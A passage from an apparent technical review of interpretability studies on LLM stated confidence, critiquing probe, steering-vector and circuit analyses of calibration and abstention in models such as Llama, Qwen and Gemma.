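*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that, in Gemma 4, the direction that predicts abstention is almost perpendicular to the one that predicts correctness. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap*, Miao and Ungar (2026) report a similar separation between accuracy and stated confidence in three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". On this view, the models have a usable estimate of their accuracy but don't use it when they give a confidence score.

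### Three prompts and two probes

The main experiments use three prompts with problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The answer-only prompt asks the model to solve a problem step by step and doesn't mention confidence. The rate-only prompt asks the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it can solve the problem, and tells it not to solve the problem. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and then the solution.

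Miao and Ungar fitted two linear probes to the model's hidden states. The first predicts how often the model solves a given problem, which they estimated by sampling many solutions. It uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and its predictions correlate with the measured rates at 0.80. The second predicts the confidence the model states. The two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

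The accuracy probe estimates how often the model solves a problem, not whether a particular answer is right. Suppose Llama solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts. The correct estimate is 60% for all 50, including the 20 failures, so even a perfect probe couldn't separate the failed attempts from the successful ones. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance of solving a problem from the chance that a finished answer is right, and argues that models need a different training target for each.

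Some of the probe's success may also come from the wording of the problems. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on easier MATH problems, the probe at the earliest informative layer had an AUROC of 0.682, slightly below the 0.695 of a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. Probes at later layers reached 0.832, so the network does add information beyond the wording, but a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how much.

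### How much the angle shows

As with the two directions in Gemma 4, a cosine similarity this close to zero is roughly what would be expected from unrelated directions. In the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude.

Fitted directions can also be nearly perpendicular even when they represent the same thing. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied a 3-million-parameter model that solves arithmetic puzzles. They derived three directions for correctness, one from a probe, one from a difference of means and one by optimizing a vector to produce right answers. In the residual stream, the optimized vector was hardly closer to the other two than a random vector would be.

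The angle between two probes' directions also doesn't measure whether their readings vary together. Suppose a hidden state has two entries that are always equal, such as (3, 3) or (7, 7). One probe reads the first entry and another reads the second. Their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, but their readings always agree. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that the ordinary angle between a probe's direction and a steering direction need not measure how related they are.

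Miao and Ungar recognized that two single directions might miss a wider connection, so they also compared subspaces. They first compressed the hidden states to 200 dimensions, which kept more than 96% of the variance. They then found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, and ran four checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Average angle between the two subspaces | 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer; about 79.1° for random subspaces |
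| Largest correlation between readings from the two subspaces | 0.40 at layer 6, and 0.23 to 0.36 at most layers |
| Predictive power left after removing the other subspace | 96% to 99% for stated confidence, 72% to 96% for accuracy |
| Variance in one quantity that the other's subspace explains | At most 5.6% |

(Random subspaces are less than 90° apart on average because two sets of ten directions overlap somewhat by chance in only 200 dimensions.)

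These checks are better evidence than the cosine, especially the last three, which don't depend only on angles. They suggest that the two signals share only a little information. At some layers, the subspaces are closer than random ones. The smallest angle between them was 56.8°, at layer 3, while random subspaces of this size would usually have a smallest angle of about 67°. Removing the stated-confidence directions also reduced the accuracy probe's predictive power by 28% at one layer.

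The accuracy subspace also seems to leave out much of the accuracy signal. The first probe's correlation of 0.80 corresponds to 64% of the variance in accuracy. The ten accuracy directions explained only 17% to 28% beyond the small part they shared with stated confidence. If the two analyses used comparable data, the comparison left out about half or more of the signal the first probe detected, and some of the omitted signal could be connected to stated confidence.

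A more basic limit is that all these measurements were made on recorded hidden states. Miao and Ungar call the removal results their strongest functional evidence, but they removed the directions from the data that the probes read, not from a running model. A network can read one direction at an early layer and write the result along a perpendicular one later, as in the earlier example with evidence u and assertiveness s. Perpendicular directions can therefore still be causally linked, though a strong link would usually leave the two readings correlated.

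### Rating and solving in one prompt

The joint prompt apparently worsens the relation between accuracy and confidence. Miao and Ungar report that a measure of alignment falls from +0.26 when the model does the two tasks separately to −0.63 when one prompt combines them. (This measure is different from the cosine between the probes, which is close to zero.) They call the change the "Reasoning Contamination Effect". They propose that hard problems produce strong activity related to effort, which the model wrongly processes as engagement, so its confidence rises on the problems that are hardest for it.

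The name is misleading, because the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution. A model that follows the instructions has not yet written any reasoning that could contaminate its rating. If the effect is real, it could come from being told to solve the problem, perhaps because the model starts preparing a solution. It could also come from another difference between the prompts, such as the rate-only prompt's instruction not to solve the problem. Pairing the rating with an unrelated second task would help separate these explanations.

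The order also explains why the effect is consistent with the evidence that reasoning improves ratings. Yoon and colleagues had models rate their answers after reasoning. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* directly compares ratings given before and after solving. On mathematics, the average AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 before solving to 0.77 after, and their ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Five open models improved less, from 0.59 to 0.62 in AUROC and from 0.33 to 0.28 in ECE.

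*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It argues that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident, but it tested its larger model, with 70 billion parameters, only without reasoning. Miao and Ungar's practical advice to get the rating in a separate pass may still be sound for models that must rate a problem in advance, but it would be a poor choice for a model that could rate its answer after working it out.

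### What the steering vector contains

Miao and Ungar needed a wide range of ratings to steer stated confidence, so they used eleven versions of the rate-only prompt, ten of them with an added note. To get the lowest ratings, they told the model that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities and should rate most problems below 20. In other notes, they asked it for caution, honesty or trust in its own reasoning. The version without a note was meant to produce ratings of 95 to 100. The steering vector is the difference between the model's average hidden states for high and low ratings.

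Adding the vector raised stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In one published series, the average rating rose with each change in steering strength, from 37.6 to 90.2 over seven settings. The vector from MATH also shifted ratings in the expected direction on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so it doesn't depend on mathematical notation or the format of the problems.

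But the vector may represent compliance with the notes. Most runs with low ratings would be those in which the prompt included an instruction to be cautious, so the vector probably includes whatever distinguishes a model with that instruction from one without it. Subtracting the vector could then have much the same effect as adding the note. One note includes the instruction to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes SteerConf, an existing method for changing confidence through prompts, as using the same wording.

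The notes could also make the vector look unrelated to accuracy. If every problem appears with every note, most of the variation in ratings comes from the notes, and the differences between easy and hard problems largely cancel out. The vector would then contain little information about accuracy, even if the model's ordinary ratings followed accuracy closely.

Finding a confidence direction doesn't require such notes, however. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* used a single prompt that asked three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to rate each answer they proposed from 0 to 9. The researchers split the ratings at the median and took the difference between the averages of 100 high-rated and 100 low-rated states. Subtracting this vector lowered ratings by 3.3 to 5.2 points. Adding it raised them by 0.9 to 1.2 points, because they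 had less room to rise. Within each model, vectors from five datasets had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 with one another.

That result makes it more plausible that Miao and Ungar's vector also includes ordinary variation in confidence. It is not evidence about accuracy, because both vectors come from trials sorted by the model's own ratings. Comparing their vector with one built from the runs without notes would be a useful check.

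### From base models to instruction-tuned models

Vectors from the three base models also changed the ratings of their instruction-tuned versions, by amounts that varied by model. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that instruction tuning leaves the confidence direction in place, and that the tuned models' overconfidence may come from failing to read out the signal.

Instruction tuning can make stated confidence less calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B stated its confidence as a percentage on MMLU, the base version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35. The instruction-tuned version had an ECE of 0.51 with the chat format and 0.65 without it.

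The transfer does not explain this difference, though, because the vector that transferred is the one that controls ratings, not the one that predicts accuracy. The transfer suggests that the tuned model still produces ratings in a similar way to its base model. It doesn't show that the base model's ratings were based on its accuracy signal, or that tuning broke such a connection. Testing that would require comparing how much changing the accuracy signal affects the ratings before and after tuning.

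### Making the model state the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar combined the accuracy probe and the steering vector into a method for correcting ratings:

1. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicts how often the model will solve the problem. A correction fitted on separate problems adjusts this prediction to match observed accuracy, and the result is the target.
2. On validation problems, the researchers steer the model at strengths from −2.0 to 2.0, in steps of 0.1, and record the average rating at each strength.
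3. They draw a smooth curve through these averages and use it to find the strength that should produce the target.
4. The model rates the problem 50 times with that strength, and the average is its final confidence.

As a made-up example, suppose the probe predicts that the model will solve a problem 30% of the time, and that steering at a strength of −1.4 produced an average rating of 30 on validation problems. The model would then be steered at −1.4 while it rates the problem. Unlike Ji and colleagues' method for hedging, this one doesn't adjust for what the model would have said without steering. Two problems with the same predicted success rate are steered at the same strength, even if the model would have rated one at 50 and the other at 95.

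The results on MATH are in percentage points. The average error is the average distance between the final confidence for a problem and the share of its 50 sampled solutions that were right.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with SteerConf | ECE after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
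| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold reduction in ECE, but the published figures give a factor of 3.4 for Qwen and 10.6 for Mistral. They also report a Brier score of 0.159 for Mistral before steering, slightly less than the square of its average error (0.400² = 0.160). That can't happen if both come from the same ratings, so they may have calculated the two figures on different data.

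The improvement is large, but ECE can fall without the ratings becoming more informative. Ghosh and colleagues found that, on 842 questions, calibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070). But its resolution, which measures how well a score separates questions with different accuracy, was only half as high.

Miao and Ungar's average error per problem is more informative, because it depends on how well the ratings fit individual problems. It fell by about half in Llama and by more in the other two. It is less clear how much of this drop required the probe. If a model fails most problems, giving every problem the same low rating would also make the average error small. The comparison with SteerConf doesn't show how much the probe contributed, because SteerConf only changes the instructions and combines several replies, while the two-stage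 method also learns from problems on which the model's accuracy is known. A fairer comparison would use the same problems to rescale the model's ordinary ratings, and another would replace each target with the average accuracy.

Even if the steered ratings are much more informative, the information comes from the probe. The researchers could skip the steering and print the probe's estimate next to the answer. Steering makes the model write that estimate, but the same procedure would make its average rating follow any other target, such as tomorrow's chance of rain.

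The method therefore supports the first half of the "readout failure" claim, that the hidden state contains information that would improve the ratings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites the finding as a dissociation between the two signals. But the method can't test the second half, that the model doesn't use this information, because the researchers themselves connected the information to the ratings, as Ji and colleagues had done for hedging.

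### Steering along the accuracy direction

The missing experiment is to steer the model along the accuracy direction and see whether its stated confidence changes. The researchers could take problems that the model usually solves and problems that it usually fails, match them on stated confidence, and compute the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. They could then add this vector at several layers under the rate-only prompt and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length. If the readout failure is complete, this vector would change stated confidence no more than the random vectors do.

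A difference of means would be better here than the probe's own direction, because Sadeghi and Becker found that directions that predict a property well are often poor at steering it. Ablating the accuracy directions during inference would add a second test.

It is difficult to find a direction that represents only accuracy. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected right and wrong answers from four instruction-tuned models and asked each model whether it believed its answer. In one example, a model answered that 14 times 14 is 197, then assigned 86% probability to "Yes, this is correct". Lu focused on cases like this, where the model endorsed a wrong answer, and on cases where it rejected a right one.

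Lu fitted directions using correctness alone, either on mathematics or on questions about film actors, and tested each on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the directions tended to score wrong answers the models had endorsed above right answers they had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87, so they tracked the models' judgments more than the truth. Lu deliberately selected these disagreements and read the hidden states after the answer, whereas Miao and Ungar's probe reads them before. Still, if an "accuracy direction" included the model's judgment, it could change the model's ratings without showing that the model uses a separate accuracy signal. Matching problems on stated confidence is meant to prevent this.

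*The Value Axis* comes closest to the missing test. The researchers wrote conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and a user scores each attempt +1 or −1. In new paragraphs written after the model had discovered the rule, they compared Qwen3-8B's hidden states just before and just after it satisfied the rule. The resulting direction therefore comes from task success, not from statements about confidence.

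They then showed Qwen3-8B 400 partial solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked whether each would probably lead to a correct answer. Steering toward success made the model say "yes" more often, and steering away from it had the opposite effect. When they asked instead whether the answer would be incorrect, the effects reversed, so the vector doesn't just make the model more likely to say "yes".

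This is evidence that an internal signal related to success can influence a model's stated confidence, which counts against a complete separation between accuracy and stated confidence in Qwen3-8B. It doesn't directly answer Miao and Ungar, because the direction could represent expected approval or general optimism instead of accuracy on the given problem. The test also used yes-or-no replies to partial solutions, not numerical ratings of unsolved problems.

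*Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports steering a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word after another, along a correctness direction. Steering lowered the probability of the answer the model had already chosen by a tiny but consistent amount, while random vectors raised it by even less. Steering didn't make the right answer more likely. The experiment measured the probability of an answer, not a stated confidence score, so it doesn't show whether a model's own accuracy signal would change the confidence it states.

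## The circuit that inflates stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a language model that make its stated confidence too high. They studied two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using questions from PopQA, NQ-Open and MMLU. They conclude that a small set of components raises the confidence ratings, largely regardless of whether the answer is true.

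### Tracing a high rating

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behavior. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early example, a group of 28 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to identify which person named in a sentence is the indirect object. Zhao and colleagues treat the feed-forward blocks and the parts of each attention head as the components. An edge connects two components if the output of one reaches the input of the other through the residual stream.

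The models first answered each question, and a second prompt then asked them to rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. A written number is hard to trace because it doesn't change smoothly with the model's activations. The researchers therefore used the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before they become probabilities:

measure = average logit of high ratings − average logit of low ratings

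The high ratings were 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and the low ones were 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. If the measure falls by 8.5, a typical high rating becomes about 5,000 times less probable relative to a typical low one.

The researchers kept only questions that the model had got wrong, and compared two runs of the rating prompt, one with the model's own answer and one with the true answer. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model said "architect", and the researchers replaced this with "politician". They searched for the circuit only in cases where the replacement clearly lowered the measure.

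Each network has more than 500,000 edges, so patching them one at a time would be slow. Attribution patching instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two runs by the gradient. The gradient is how fast the measure responds to a small change in that activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unreliable when the gradient is close to zero at the point where the researcher computes it.

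Suppose the measure rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 4 in one run and 0 in the other, so its true effect on the measure is 1. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the simple estimate is also zero. Zhao and colleagues used a variant that averages the gradient over points between the two runs. Here the average is 0.25, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives the correct effect of 1.

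Removing the 3,000 highest-ranked edges, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the signal. Removing 3,000 random edges would probably eliminate much less of it, but the study does not include that comparison.

The ranking method can also be sensitive to its settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings of the same kind of method on a different task, and the circuit it found in a Llama model shared less than a tenth of its edges with the typical one. Zhao and colleagues checked the effects of other changes. At least nine of the top ten components stayed in place when they changed which ratings counted as high or low, and six to eight stayed when they reworded the request for a rating.

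### Late feed-forward blocks

The circuit consists mainly of feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers, acting at the last token of the prompt. This would fit Kumaran and colleagues' account, in which Gemma stores its confidence after the answer and reads it out at the end.

Within each model, the circuit was similar across the three sets of questions. In a follow-up on Qwen2.5-7B, nine of the top ten components were the same for PopQA and NQ-Open. This overlap is less striking because all nine are feed-forward blocks from the last ten of the model's 28 layers. The tenth component was the remaining block for NQ-Open and an attention head for PopQA. Late blocks directly affect whatever the model writes next, so the overlap could partly mean that ratings, like other outputs, take their final form late in the network.

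The researchers also applied the same method to the same PopQA questions in Qwen2.5-3B, but traced the answer instead of the rating. Only three of the top ten components were in both circuits, and the edges' scores in the two circuits were almost unrelated. This suggests that many of the components the method picks out for ratings are not ones it would pick out for every output.

Mazzaccara and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B has no dedicated features for certainty. It expresses certainty by default, through many features that are also active when it is uncertain. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty left all its certain answers unchanged. A compact circuit could still fit these findings, because one feed-forward block can contain thousands of features, so a circuit of ten blocks can be a broad collection of them. The default was also strongest for ratings. On puzzles that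 called for doubt, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time in its wording and 80% when it gave a number.

### The model's own answer and the true answer

Replacing a wrong answer with the true one changes more than its truth. The new answer has different words, may have a different length and is not the one the model chose. To see which change mattered, Zhao and colleagues repeated the search in Qwen2.5-3B with four kinds of replacement:

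| Replacement | Example, for "architect" | Average fall in the measure | Top ten components in common with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | 8.50 | 10 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | 8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | 8.68 | 7 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered the measure nearly as much as the true one, through the same ten components. Zhao and colleagues infer that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

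But a model that faithfully reported its evidence could produce the same table if that evidence were wrong. Suppose its evidence makes "architect" 80% likely, "politician" and "priest" 5% each, and "board game" impossible. It would rate them 80, 5, 5 and 0. Replacing "architect" with any of the others would lower the rating sharply, and the same blocks could write the rating every time.

The choice of cases makes this explanation hard to exclude. The study uses only questions that the model got wrong, and the main analysis leaves out those on which seeing the true answer raised the model's confidence. Ratings in the omitted cases would be the most likely to show sensitivity to the truth. Zhao and colleagues traced these cases separately and found a circuit that had more attention heads and shared none of the original circuit's top ten components. They interpret this as evidence that the original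 circuit is specific to overconfidence. It also means that their claim about insensitivity to truth applies to a selected set of errors, not to the model's ratings in general.

A better test would include questions that the model gets right. If the circuit responds only to commitment, it should raise ratings equally for right and wrong answers, even when the model's other signals favor the right ones. (The large falls in the table also show that ratings can depend heavily on the answer, whereas some training methods start from evidence that they hardly depend on it at all.)

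### Recall and uncertainty in the same components

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and found that the components involved in recalling facts and those involved in representing uncertainty were "largely, albeit not entirely, the same".

They measured uncertainty with a probe trained to predict what share of 32 sampled answers to each question were right, using the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question. They then disturbed the network in different places to see whether the probe's estimate changed along with the model's ability to answer.

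In one experiment, they erased the subject of a question, such as "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" in a question about his religion, and restored the original hidden state at one location at a time. If a location matters equally for recall and uncertainty, restoring it should move the probability of the right answer and the probe's estimate the same fraction of the way back to their original values. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation across locations.

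One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View, where restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's estimate but made the answer "Google" less likely. Information about uncertainty also often reached the end of the question through attention heads in different layers from those that carried information about the answer.

A second experiment removed one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. Changes in the probe's estimate predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, but they explained a median of only 33% of the variation. For Llama 2 13B on one set, the prediction was worse than assuming the same accuracy after every removal. Some agreement is also expected because the answer and the probe's estimate both depend on the last layer's state, so severe damage to earlier layers affects both.

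The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Teplica and colleagues found where the network produces information that an outside probe can use to estimate accuracy. They did not ask the models for confidence ratings, so they did not test whether the models use this information when they write one. Zhao and colleagues studied the components that write the rating. A network could produce the information while recalling a fact, but the later components that write the rating could make little use of it.

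The studies also used nearly opposite sets of questions. Teplica and colleagues excluded questions from the restoration experiment if the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, because no components could then be said to contribute to a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues used only questions the model got wrong. Their circuit for factual recall therefore comes from cases in which recall failed, so it is a poor guide to how recall and ratings relate when the model knows the answer.

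Zhao and colleagues interpret the small overlap between their two circuits as a structural mismatch between stated confidence and factual knowledge. But separate components can still be connected, and the researchers' method could miss such a connection. It compares two runs with the same question and different answers, so the hidden states at the question's tokens are identical in both. Edges that carry information from those tokens therefore score zero, even if they strongly affect the rating. This would include any edges that carry the signal Teplica and colleagues studied, which comes from the end of the question. To test whether the late blocks use that signal, researchers could patch the question's hidden states between questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong.

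### Lower ratings and more informative ratings

Zhao and colleagues next intervened on the top-ranked components to correct the ratings. Mean ablation replaced each component's output at the last token with its average over the runs that contained the true answer. Steering subtracted a fraction α of the average difference between the two kinds of run. They applied both interventions to every question, including those the model had answered correctly.

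On PopQA, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.570 to 0.018 with mean ablation and to 0.020 with the best steering strength. Steering was more reliable on other questions. On MMLU, steering reduced Llama's ECE by 57%, compared with 3% for mean ablation.

These reductions don't show that the ratings became better at identifying errors. If a model gets 20% of questions right and rates every answer at 20%, its ECE is 0, and its Brier score is

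0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

Llama's accuracy on PopQA was probably very close to 20%. The study also tried temperature scaling, which can lower a high rating toward 50% but not below it. If scaling moved every rating to 50%, the remaining ECE would be 50% minus the accuracy. The ECE after scaling was 0.302, which would put the accuracy at 19.8%.

The table compares the published results with a constant rating equal to the model's accuracy, which was 20.8% on NQ-Open and 62.5% on MMLU for Qwen2.5-3B.

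| Model and questions | Setting | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | Lowest ECE | 0.570 | about 0.02 | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| Llama, PopQA | Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Qwen, MMLU | Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

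The most impressive result, in the first row, has the same Brier score as rating every answer 20%. At a weaker steering strength, Llama's ratings were less well calibrated but had a better Brier score than that constant rating, so they still separated right from wrong answers to some degree. Choosing the setting with the lowest ECE seems to have removed most of that separation. For Qwen on MMLU, a constant rating would have had a better ECE and Brier score.

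Stronger steering probably pushed nearly all of Qwen's ratings to zero. At α = 0.8 on PopQA, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, which a model with 17% accuracy would get by rating every answer at 0. On NQ-Open at the same strength, the scores were 0.201 and 0.204, also close to the model's accuracy there.

This suggests a simple reason why calibration improves up to a moderate steering strength and then gets worse. Steering may lower all confidence ratings uniformly, in which case ECE would fall until the average rating reached the model's accuracy and rise once it dropped below. Zhao and colleagues instead propose that strong steering disrupts other useful computations, or that an average direction fits individual questions poorly.

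The study reports no AUROC, which would be especially useful before and after steering because a uniform push could either preserve the order of the ratings or collapse them into a few low values. According to Zhao and colleagues, the original ratings already discriminated poorly, so there may have been little to preserve.

Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the model's ratings to the observed chance of being right, is an easier way to lower ECE. It gave a lower ECE than either intervention in all four published comparisons, and reduced Llama's to 0.008 on PopQA. It needs questions with known answers, but so does choosing the best steering strength. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to outperform such methods, and present the fall in ECE as further causal evidence for the circuit. The fall is good evidence that changing these components can lower ratings, but weaker evidence that they are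 the main source of the inflation, because there is no comparison that changes random components by a similar amount.

Ren and colleagues try to target confident errors more directly, in multiple-choice questions. They sort a model's answers by correctness and answer probability, then look for attention heads that support its confident wrong answers but not its confident right ones. They switch off the highest-ranked heads, usually six to eight, and report better calibration without a loss of accuracy. Sorting by correctness is an advantage over Zhao and colleagues' design. But switching off heads changes the answer probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same heads affect the confidence a model states.

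In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced ECE from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA, but mean ablation barely reduced it on NQ-Open, from 0.626 to 0.615. This 7-billion-parameter model was the largest in the study, and much larger ones may produce their ratings differently.

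## Whether the direction that predicts errors also changes abstention

A more direct test of whether a model uses its accuracy signal is to find a direction that predicts errors, steer along it and see whether the model abstains more often. Sadeghi and Becker ran a test close to this one on three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They also show that the best direction for predicting a property is often a poor one for steering, so even if steering has no effect, the model may still use the signal.

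### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average hidden states of two groups of examples, such as true and false statements. The usual steering vector is the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀. A standard probe, the linear discriminant, adjusts this difference for the variation within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the hidden state varies within a group and which entries vary together. The adjustment gives noisy directions less weight and lets the probe use one entry to cancel noise in another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the two vectors point the same way if the states vary equally in every direction.

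*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-dimensional example in which the two directions differ. The group averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15).

1. The difference of means is (3, 0).
2. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so Σ⁻¹ has rows (0.15, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.02), all divided by 0.063.
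3. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by (3, 0) gives (0.45, 0.90) / 0.063, or about (7.1, 14.3), which points the same way as (1, 2).

The two directions are 63° apart. The second entry has the same average in both groups, yet the probe gives it twice the weight of the first. The second entry helps because its noise tends to be opposite to the first entry's, so adding the two cancels much of the noise. If the groups are normally distributed, the first entry alone misclassifies about 7% of examples and the probe about 1%.

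If the later layers of a network respond only to the first entry, a push of length 1 along the difference of means has an effect of 1, while a push of the same length along the probe's direction has an effect of only 0.45. If the later layers respond to the first entry plus twice the second, the probe's direction has the larger effect, 2.24 against 1. Which direction steers better therefore depends on how the later layers respond to the state, and we can't determine that from the two groups of examples.

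### Fourteen directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions between the two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. In the two-dimensional example, setting λ to 0.585, the average variance of the two entries, gives a direction 22° from the difference of means.

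They tested thirteen values of λ, plus the difference of means itself, on two properties: the truth of answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and whether each of 2,000 Yelp reviews was positive. The main experiments used one layer per model, a little before the middle. To compare steering fairly, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same amount.

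As predicted, steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means than the best probes were, for both properties in all three models. The best probes had λ near the average variance and AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the direction at the average variance moved the models' preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. The contrast was most striking in Gemma, where the difference of means barely separated true answers from false ones (AUROC 0.60) but still steered the model.

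The pattern also held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, property and layer. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the difference of means didn't steer at all. A second prediction was that some intermediate direction would steer at least 10% better than the difference of means. This held for sentiment but not for truthfulness, and the advantage for sentiment disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering used the same texts.

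The researchers then transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps between the models' hidden states, fitted on unrelated text. To transfer a steering vector, they applied the map from the first model to the second. Transferring a probe w requires the reverse map, N, which turns a hidden state h of the second model into a state of the first. Since w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, the probe to use in the second model is Nᵀw.

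Probes carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the second model's own vector, a smaller share than for probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC has a ceiling, which makes the carried probes look better. On a scale without a ceiling, steering vectors still kept the smaller share in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. The models seem to be more alike in how a property can be read than in how it can be changed, but the maps between them fitted the test texts poorly, which could explain some of the loss in steering.

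### A direction for "unknown"

For the abstention experiment, each model received 4,000 PopQA questions and could reply "I don't know". For each question, it gave its most likely answer once and five more answers with random sampling. Sadeghi and Becker call a wrong answer a confident error if none of the six answers was right and at least four of the five samples repeated the wrong one. They call it an uncertain error if at most two samples repeated it.

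They built the "unknown" direction by comparing questions on which none of the six answers was right with questions on which at least one was. Abstentions counted as answers that weren't right. The models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions, and abstentions made up 82% of the first group in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma. As the researchers acknowledge, the direction therefore mainly separates questions that the model will decline from questions that it will answer correctly. It was likely to change abstention whether or not the model uses an accuracy signal.

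Before steering, they compared a probe for the same distinction with a simple measure of the model's output, the entropy of its probabilities for the first token of the answer. The table shows how often each method flagged the two kinds of error, using thresholds that also flagged about a tenth of correct answers.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors flagged by entropy | 78% | 63% | 88% |
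| Confident errors flagged by entropy | 22% | 24% | 41% |
| Difference, entropy (points) | 56 | 39 | 47 |
| Difference, probe (points) | 28 | 32 | 21 |

Entropy separated the two kinds of error better than the probe, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71, although the difference was not significant in Qwen. The comparison is biased toward entropy because the researchers defined the two kinds by how often the model repeated an answer across samples, which depends on the same output probabilities. They had also trained the probe for a different task, which was to distinguish questions where none of the six answers was right from the rest. The probe beat entropy on that task in Llama and Gemma.

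Neither method is much help with confident errors. Even in Gemma, entropy missed 59% of them.

### What steering changed

Steering along the difference of means toward "unknown" raised abstention by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
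| Right answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

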